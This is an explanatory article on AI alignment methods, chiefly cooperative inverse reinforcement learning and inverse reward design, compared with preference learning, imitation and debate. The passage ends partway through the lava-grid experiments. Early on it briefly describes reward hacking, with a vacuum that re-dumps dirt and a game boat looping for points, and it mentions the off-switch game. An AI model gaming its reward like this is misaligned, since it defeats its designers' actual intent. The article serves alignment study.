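# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning compared with reward learning, imitation and debate

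## What do these methods try to learn from people?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want them to do. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really have in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this warning as one of the earliest statements of the problem.

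Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), inverse reward design, learning from human feedback, imitation and debate all rely on human input. A person may show an AI system how to do a task, pick the better of two attempts, write down a score for the system to maximise, or judge an argument between two systems. The methods differ in how they treat this input. For example, imitation copies a demonstration directly, while CIRL treats it as evidence of a goal the person has not stated.

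### Why people do not simply write the goal down

A *reward function* is a rule that scores every outcome or action by how good it is for the human. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives these scores as reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. If the rule is slightly wrong, the system gets better at something the human doesn't want.

The standard example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. A designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximise that score by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor. The fault is in the score, which rewards cleaning when the designer wanted a clean floor. Russell and Norvig suggest instead awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise.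 Even under this score, a robot that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same average as one that cleans hard and then takes long breaks. The designer may well prefer one of them, but may never have considered the question.

The dirt count is a *proxy reward*, a reward function that someone writes, or an algorithm learns, to stand in for what the person really wants. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing boat in a video game that loops in place to collect points and never wins the race.

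Mistakes in specifying a reward are harder to spot in ordinary tasks than in these examples, where they are obvious in hindsight. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a good driver trades off many things at once and would struggle to write down exact weights for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the examples of wiping a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can tell a properly scrambled egg from a ruined one, but a robot's reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "properly scrambled" in those terms.

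### Decisions, hidden facts and beliefs

The literature describes tasks in a shared vocabulary, and a commute to work is enough to explain it.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a task that unfolds in steps. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. For a commuter, the state is her location and the time, and the actions are waiting for the bus and walking. The bus comes with some probability, and arriving early earns more reward than arriving late. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "wait ten minutes, then walk." The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

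A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is the same kind of problem with part of the state hidden. The commuter faces one if her bus may have broken down out of sight. She then has a reason to check her phone, even though this brings her no closer to work, because the information may change what she does next.

For a woman waiting for a bus, the *prior* is the probability she gives to a breakdown before she sees any evidence, say one in twenty. Her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards, and twenty minutes at an empty stop will raise it well above one in twenty. Several of the methods reason about a person's goal in the same way. They treat the goal, like the breakdown, as a hidden fact about the world, and whatever the person does as evidence about it.

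### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns high reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and building agents that act well in some domain.

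*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats Ng and Russell's reason for inferring a goal rather than copying behaviour, which is that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". For example, a record of every turn a taxi driver made in Leeds is useless in Lyon, but the goal of reaching the destination quickly without hitting anyone applies in both cities.

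However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, one that gives every outcome the same reward makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration without explaining it. Early algorithms chose the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beat the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead kept all the candidates and gave each a probability, based on a prior over reward functions and the expert's actions. This has the advantage of recording how much uncertainty remains.

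"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn people's reward function by watching them and then act on it. The first is that the robot may adopt the human's reward function as its own. If it watches someone in the morning and correctly infers a strong desire for coffee, it will then want coffee itself, which helps nobody. The paper treats this as easy to fix by giving the robot a fixed objective, to maximise reward *for the human*, which it should get better at as it learns the human's reward function.

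Their other, more fundamental objection is that IRL assumes the observed person is doing a task efficiently, as if no robot were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A person who wants the robot to learn would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't model this kind of teaching or questioning, and CIRL began as an attempt to include it.

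### How much a choice reveals

People do not always choose what is best for them, so any method that infers goals from choices needs a *human model*, an assumed link between what a person wants and what that person does, says or chooses. The most common one is *Boltzmann rationality*. It says that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

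$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } a)$$

The probability of each option is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. If someone values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and β is 1, then coffee gets exp(1), about 2.72, and tea gets exp(0), which is 1. The probability of coffee is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%, and the probability of tea is about 27%. Only the gap between the values matters, so values of 101 and 100 would give the same result.

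The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, both exponentials equal 1, so the person is equally likely to pick either option, whatever they want. At β = 5, the same person takes coffee more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this range, from random to error-free choice, among the model's practical attractions.

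An assistant (the AI in any of these methods, which the early papers call the robot) uses the formula to infer a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to prefer coffee by 1 or tea by 1. With β at 1, seeing the person choose one cup of coffee raises the probability of "prefers coffee" from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. With β at 5, a single cup raises it past 99%. The assumed β therefore determines how much the assistant infers from one choice, and the assistant can't tell from that choice which β is right. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), overestimating β is particularly harmful.

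The formula has become common ground for the field because "choice" can cover so much. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to almost every kind of human input that earlier researchers had used:

- A comparison is a choice between the two behaviours on show.
- A demonstration is a choice among all the behaviours the person could have demonstrated.
- A written reward function is a choice among all the reward functions the designer could have written, which the designer judges by the behaviour each would produce.
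- Switching a robot off is a choice over letting it carry on, and so tells the robot that its plan was worse than stopping.

The person sees all the options only in the comparison. In the other cases, the assistant has to guess what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

Jeon and colleagues give a reason to model people's choices with the Boltzmann formula. If all one knows about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some distance of the best available, the formula is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. The larger the distance, the lower the β. This justifies the formula as a cautious default, but it is not evidence that people's real mistakes follow the pattern. Economists and marketing researchers often use a different model, in which people maximise values altered by random noise.

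### The five methods

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, without a reward function. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the expert's action in each state as the correct answer and trains the policy to predict it. Imitation learning is by far the oldest of the five methods. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites work on behavioural cloning from 1991 and 1995.

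*CIRL*, introduced in 2016 and also called an *assistance game*, is a cooperative game in which a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. Both do better if the assistant learns this function, which gives the human a reason to teach it and the assistant a reason to learn it.

*Learning from human feedback* took its modern form in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of an AI system's behaviour and trained a neural network to predict which clip people would prefer. The AI system was then trained using these predictions as its reward. Developers later applied this method to large language models under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

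*Inverse reward design* (IRD), also from 2017, treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one, valid mainly in the situations its designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, the assistant stays unsure what the designer would have wanted, so it plans cautiously.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks the winner. The method depends on the paper's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

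### Unknown goals and uncheckable work

Suppose a couple hire a builder to redo their kitchen. The builder may not know what they want, because they have never said whether they would give up a window for more cupboards. Or the builder may know exactly what they want, but the couple may be unable to tell whether the new beam will hold up the ceiling. Talking more about their tastes solves the first problem, but it doesn't help them judge the beam.

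AI systems raise both difficulties, and the five methods are easiest to understand by which one each was built to address. CIRL, IRD and preference learning mainly address the cupboard problem, where the AI does not know what the person wants and uses the person's actions, written rewards or comparisons as evidence. Debate mainly addresses the beam problem, where the person does not know whether the AI's work is good. Researchers call this *scalable oversight*, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes as the search for human feedback that still works on systems of superhuman intelligence, with debate as the best-known proposal.

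Irving and colleagues explain the difference by ranking tasks by how much a person can do unaided. For some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, a person can show the AI what to do, and imitation is enough in principle. For others, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, nobody can give the demonstration but anyone can recognise a good result, so preference learning is suited to them. A third group of tasks has results that a person cannot judge unaided, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice. People can still compare answers on these tasks, but the data record only which answer looked better, which may not be the one that was better, and collecting more comparisons does not correct this.

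This division is not clean, and researchers have drawn others. The survey *AI Alignment* places CIRL under scalable oversight, next to debate. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, sorts the methods by their output. He groups IRL, IRD and preference learning because they produce an explicit reward function, and debate with imitation because they train behaviour without one. His division matters for safety, since an explicit reward function lets a system outperform its teachers but also lets strong optimisation magnify a small error in what the system learned. It is less useful for comparing what the human must be able to do, which is where these methods differ most. A person who supplies a demonstration must be able to do the task, a person who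 compares two clips must be able to recognise success, and a debate judge must be able to follow an argument about work they could neither do nor assess unaided.

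## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning work?

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen task as its running example of a CIRL game. A person wants tomato soup. Her assistant knows that she wants either soup or a sandwich, but she can't tell it which. They act together, each adding one ingredient or doing nothing at each step, and the assistant can see what she adds.

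### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by listing its parts:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states of the world. In the kitchen, a state is how much of each ingredient is ready. $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the assistant, and *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, each of which determines the reward function *R*. In the kitchen, θ is the recipe, and *R* is 1 if the pair make the right dish and 0 otherwise. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

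At the start of the game, the state and θ are drawn at random from $P_0$. The human sees θ and the assistant does not, but both know $P_0$, which gives the assistant its prior. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. In many later papers, the players take turns instead.

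The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, though the definition requires neither. The off-switch game, a 2017 model of whether a robot would let a person turn it off, also relies on the assistant's uncertainty about θ.

### The earlier hidden-goal model

Before CIRL, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described a model of this kind, the *hidden-goal MDP*, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In it, an assistant sees the state of the world and everything a person does, but not her goal. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the reward from her point of view. *AssistanceZero* (2025), an attempt to solve much larger problems, credits both this paper and the CIRL paper with introducing assistance games under different names.

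In one test, Fern and colleagues used a tool that suggests folders when a user opens or saves a file. They ran it on 810 recorded requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders, with a simulated user who accepted any suggestion that shortened the path. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for the existing research tool and 2.6 for the Windows default. They also distinguish assistance from imitation by noting that we expect a secretary to learn about us but not usually to replace us.

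Hidden-goal MDPs differ from CIRL mainly in how they treat the human. In a hidden-goal MDP, she is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one. The assistant can treat her actions as evidence of her goal, but she is oblivious to it and never chooses an action because of what it will learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make her a second player, which allows their model to include teaching.

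### Planning for two players at once

A solution to a CIRL game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. Problems with two decision-makers who each hold private information are usually extremely hard, because each may have to reason about everything the other could have seen. General algorithms for them take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. In CIRL, though, the only private information is θ, which never changes.

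Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees only what both players see, which excludes θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "if you want soup, add tomatoes, and if you want a sandwich, add bread." The human then follows the part that applies to her. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, giving |S| × |Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with 1,000 states and four recipes would have 4,000. For any pair of policies in the original game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same reward.

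As a result, the assistant doesn't have to remember the whole history of play. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief about θ and, for the human, θ itself. Once the assistant has updated the probability it gives to each recipe, it doesn't need to remember who added the tomatoes or when.

The problem is still hard. POMDPs are *PSPACE-complete*, which means nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on all of them as they grow. Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal MDPs are equally hard, even when the outcome of every action is certain and the human's policy is fixed.

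### Why an expert is not the best teacher

In many systems, a person first shows the assistant what to do, and the assistant then works alone. It gets no new evidence in this second phase, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ under its current belief.

If the human acts as an expert in the first phase, she takes whatever action earns the most immediate reward, as if nobody were learning from her. The assistant's *best response*, the policy that earns the most given hers, is then to use IRL to form a belief about θ and choose the actions that maximize reward for the average θ under that belief. IRL is therefore the right method for an assistant whose human behaves this way.

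However, the human can often do better by behaving differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games, once the assistant uses IRL, the expert policy is no longer the human's best response. If $\pi^E$ is the expert policy and *br* stands for "best response to", they write this as

$$br(br(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

The proof uses a small game about making paperclips and staples, in which a person with a very slight preference gives up a little reward to show how slight it is. Users who understand how an IRL system learns therefore have a reason to break the assumption the system relies on about their behavior, and designers should expect them to do so.

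Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the size of this effect in simulation. A human steers a robot from the middle of a grid while the assistant watches, and the assistant then has to steer from a random position. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of features, each strongest around a known point on the map, and θ is the list of weights. The simulated expert heads for the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the assistant learns where that square is and little else. The simulated teacher instead chooses the path τ that maximises

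$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second penalizes any gap between the features on her path, $\phi(\tau)$, and the features the assistant would expect to see on average if θ were true, $\phi_\theta$. The number η sets the weight of this penalty. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the teacher visits both areas of high reward, and the assistant estimates the map much more accurately.

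The experiment compared teaching with expert demonstration on 500 random reward parameters, with 3 features and with 10. The main measure was *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the inferred θ instead of the true one. Teaching led to less regret, and the inferred reward was also closer to the true one on two other measures. On those two measures, the advantage of teaching was larger with 3 features, probably because there was less to teach.

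A follow-up experiment varied how rational the assistant assumed the teacher was, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path. Assuming a little noise lets the assistant tell them apart. These experiments involved no real people, so they show that teaching would help this kind of assistant, but not that people teach this way.

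### When the assistant expects to be taught

In the grid experiment, the assistant still interpreted the teacher's actions as those of an expert. It could learn more by recognising that she was teaching. In the literature, a *pedagogic* human chooses actions partly for what they reveal, and a *pragmatic* assistant interprets those actions with that in mind. A *literal* assistant uses ordinary IRL.

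Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. A person and an assistant have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. She wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, while the L needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Say the assistant starts out giving the wide shape a probability of 20%, and she puts her block beside the stack. A person who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and a person who wanted the L would do it half the time. A literal assistant therefore raises its probability for the wide shape to

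$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The assistant still assigns the L a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If she wanted the wide shape, she could not have prevented this, because putting her own block on top would also have ruined it. The same thing happens whenever the assistant's prior for the wide shape is below one third, even if it assumes that she is more rational.

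A pragmatic assistant considers where the person would have put the block if she wanted to be understood. A block on top fits only the L, so she would have put it there if she wanted the L. She put it beside the stack, so she must want the wide shape. Neither move hinders the pair, because they can still finish the right shape after it. This reasoning assumes that she allows for some chance that a literal assistant makes a mistake. If she were certain that it would build the L after either move, she would have no reason to prefer one when she wanted the L.

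Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution if each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. They leave open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had earlier worked out the general case, with a human who makes mistakes. They assume that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula:

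$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta))$$

Here *b* is the assistant's belief, and *Q* is the total reward the pair can expect after taking actions $a_H$ and $a_R$ in state *s*. An action that corrects a mistaken belief makes the assistant more useful later, which raises *Q*, so the human tends to teach when doing so gives a higher *Q* overall. The assistant assumes she chooses this way when it updates its belief.

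Her choice depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues handle this circularity by working backwards from the end of the task to find a policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

In one of their simulated cooking tasks, the human wants soup but the assistant believes she wants salad. At her second turn she does nothing. A pragmatic assistant concludes that she wants soup, because a person who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. A literal assistant sees exactly the same actions and never works it out. With four recipes, the pair succeeded this often:

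| Human's rationality | Literal assistant, human not teaching | Pragmatic assistant, human teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps at β = 1, where the human's choices are so noisy that they carry little information however the assistant interprets them.

### Solving larger games

The coordinator's problem grows exponentially with the number of goals, because its rule for the human must give an action for every θ. It has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$ possible instructions at each step. If each player can add one of three ingredients or wait, each has four actions, so four recipes give 1,024 instructions and ten recipes give more than four million.

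Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through these rules. The human knows θ, so anyone who has the assistant's plan for responding to her can calculate her best action directly. Planning algorithms for POMDPs work backwards, using a *Bellman update* to compute the value of a plan from the values of the plans that could follow it. Malik and colleagues put her choice inside this step:

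$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The value of plan σ in state *s* (which here includes θ) is the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, assuming the human picks her best action. After seeing that action, the assistant continues with plan $v(a^H)$. The search now covers only the assistant's actions, four in the kitchen, and the solution is still optimal. The calculation can also replace the maximum with another rule for her choices, such as the Boltzmann formula, provided the rule is known and her choices depend on these values.

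With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new one handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds.

In the solutions, the human again taught the robot without being programmed to. A human who wanted soup added tomatoes, which the sandwich does not use. One who wanted a sandwich waited, which would have wasted a turn if she were cooking alone.

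Malik and colleagues then paired different simulated humans with different assistants on a task with four recipes. A rational human who taught succeeded every time, both with a pragmatic assistant and with a literal one that assumed she was rational. When the human did not teach, average success fell to about 70% if she was rational and 41% if she was noisy. In this task, whether the human taught mattered more than whether the assistant expected her to.

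In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with both kinds of assistant on a screen. The pragmatic assistant did significantly better with five recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Although the participants knew which assistant was built on the assumption that people would teach it, many said they had behaved much the same way with both.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when the designer does not know whether people will teach. Write $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal human and assistant, $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant, and *U* for the reward they share. They prove that in any game with a shared reward,

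$$U(H_1,R_1) \geq U(H_1,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_1)$$

Each step follows from the definitions. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, the pedagogic human $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as the literal human $H_0$ does, and $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. So wrongly assuming that the human is literal is never worse than wrongly assuming that the human is pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 online participants, some of whom knew that another person would learn from them. The literal assistant inferred the reward at least as accurately as the pragmatic one, even from participants who were trying to teach. This is better evidence than a pilot with 12 people, and it counts against relying on a pragmatic assistant in practice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of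 them is wrong, because it responds more to what they do. They support this with proofs and a simulation of the block task, but not with data from people.

### What CIRL assumes about the human

CIRL assumes that the human has a reward function, that it stays fixed throughout the game, and that she knows it. But people often learn what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) relaxes the last assumption by modelling a person who is still discovering her preferences, and finds that a person who learns better alone does not always make a better partner for the assistant.

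The assistant also needs a correct model of the human. The early results assumed that the human is perfectly rational. Malik and colleagues drop that assumption, but they still need to know the rule the human uses to choose actions.

The two players must also start from the same prior over θ. In Fisac and colleagues' version, the human then tracks the assistant's belief, or at least estimates it from the assistant's actions. Otherwise she can't tell which action would correct a mistake.

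Finally, the human and the assistant have to agree on what the signals mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, and so does reversing them, as long as both players do the same. If the human matches and the assistant reverses, she gets the wrong object every time, even though each strategy would be optimal if the other player used the same convention. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the theory does not guarantee that an assistant will choose it.

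The coordinator argument assumes that a designer could program both players to follow an agreed plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their original paper that this is "clearly infeasible in reality" because one of the players is a person. The optimal pair's performance is therefore an upper limit on what a human and an assistant could achieve together, and how they would reach it is a separate question.

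### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for a simpler game played repeatedly. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference may change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

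They measure success by *assistance regret*. For *T* rounds and a number α between 0 and 1, it is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the players earned. Setting α to 1 would compare the players with the best pair's full score. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set it to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair would have earned 1,000 points, the players' target is about 632.

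They give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret against this target grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a change of policy through a sequence of actions, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,000 points without the code and 100 with it. In both cases the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

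No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this 63% unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In a simple case, the human's actions serve only as signals, and each of the assistant's responses satisfies some of her possible preferences. With five signals, a fixed policy can use at most five responses, so finding the best policy means choosing the five that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best answer is NP-hard. The problem is hard even though the human and the assistant have the same goal.

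The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance. If an opponent could choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds, then with three preferences and two signals, any pair of learners would score on average at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed pair, however long they played.

The guarantee depends on Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' assistant seeing the reward after each round. In the original 2016 definition, however, the assistant's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has observed. An assistant that sees the true reward can learn by trial and error which response to each signal leads to high reward, without a known model of why the human sent it. But designers usually lack a reliable measure of how well things went for the human.

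The human's task is also demanding. The assistant can run a fairly standard learning algorithm, but the proof applies only if the human computes a good joint policy for both players from all her past preferences and then follows her half of it, or does something close to this.

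## What does inverse reward design assume about a written reward?

Inverse reward design (IRD) requires less of the human than most versions of CIRL. It resembles a CIRL game with two phases. In the first, she writes one reward function and checks that it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. In the second, the assistant acts alone and has to work out what she would have wanted in situations she never tested.

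Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of Alice, an engineer programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, and wants it to keep off the grass. Her reward function covers both and works well wherever she tries it. When the robot later meets lava, which Alice never thought to penalise, it may drive straight in if it takes her reward function literally.

### A reward function as evidence

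IRD rests on the assumption that the more true reward the behaviour produced by a proxy reward earns *in the training environment*, the more likely a designer is to write that proxy. If the training maps have no lava, a reward that penalises only grass and one that penalises both grass and lava lead to the same paths. Alice's choice of the first is therefore no evidence against the second, and the robot should treat both as possible true rewards.

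Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who says "some of the apples are red" usually means that not all of them are, because otherwise she would have said "all". An IRD assistant likewise considers what the designer could have written instead.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that written rewards are worth keeping, even if they are only one kind of evidence about what people want, because they let people ask for behaviour they could not demonstrate. For example, nobody can control every motor of a robot arm by hand, but a person can give it a series of points to pass through and let software find the movements.

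### From the proxy to the true reward

IRD describes each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights in the proxy, $w^*$ for the true weights and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The probability that the designer writes a given proxy is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

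This is the Boltzmann formula again. The value of each proxy is the true reward the robot would earn on average in training by following that proxy. The policy π is the designer's model of how the robot behaves when given a proxy.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior over true rewards:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

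Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features over the robot's paths in training, $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has a dirt path and a shortcut across grass, and Alice can write one of two proxies, one for each route. She writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt path. She may or may not mind grass, and she may or may not mind lava, which makes four candidate rewards, each with a prior of 25%. If she minds grass, the dirt path is worth 1 and the shortcut 0, and if she doesn't, the values are reversed. With β at 1, her choice of proxy raises the probability that she minds grass from 50% to 73%. The probability that she minds lava stays at 50% because neither route crosses lava.

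Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ means that only the gaps between values matter, as before, so a candidate reward can't fit the evidence better by adding the same number of points to every path.

However, $\tilde Z(w)$ is very hard to compute. It sums over every possible proxy, of which there may be infinitely many, and the robot must solve a planning problem to find its behaviour under each one. The robot also needs a separate value of $\tilde Z$ for each candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

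One is to sample *N* proxies and add up only those. In the version Hadfield-Menell gives,

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ describes the robot's behaviour under sampled proxy *i* and $\phi_w$ its behaviour under the candidate itself. The assistant plans once for each sample and reuses the result for every candidate. It includes the candidate's own behaviour because nothing scores higher under that candidate, and the largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials.

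The other approximation sums over possible paths instead of possible proxies, which turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would behave under the proxy in training, then infers a reward as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the larger β is.

### Planning when the reward is uncertain

This inference alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot maximises expected reward, it acts on the average of the candidate rewards and ignores how much they differ.

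*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how penalizing uncertainty can change the route an assistant takes across a small grid. The assistant learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward. It has a nearly exact estimate of the reward of every tile except one on the short route to the goal, where its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When it plans with the average reward after learning, crossing that tile is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, crossing is worth only 2.7, so it goes around.

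Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different rule. The robot draws a set of candidate weights from its posterior and picks the path that does best under the worst of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The robot is more cautious with more samples, because a larger set is more likely to include a very bad candidate. The robot can also take the worst candidate separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. This is more pessimistic, but it worked much better in the paper's tests. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests that this is because the robot has only a sample from the posterior. To judge a whole path correctly, a single sampled candidate has to be pessimistic about every dangerous terrain at once, while the step-by-step rule needs only one pessimistic candidate for each terrain.

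Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a feature's zero is usually arbitrary. An action with the value 0 for every feature has a reward of 0 under every candidate, so the robot will choose it over any action that scores below 0 under at least one candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several ways to set the zero. Giving the starting state a reward of 0 makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. Setting the zero at the average features seen in training makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. This choice of zero performed best, probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps.

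### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on grid maps they call *Lavaland*. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared IRD with a robot that planned with the proxy as written.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The literal robot used whatever weight the proxy put on lava, while the IRD robot was uncertain about that weight because training gave no information about it.

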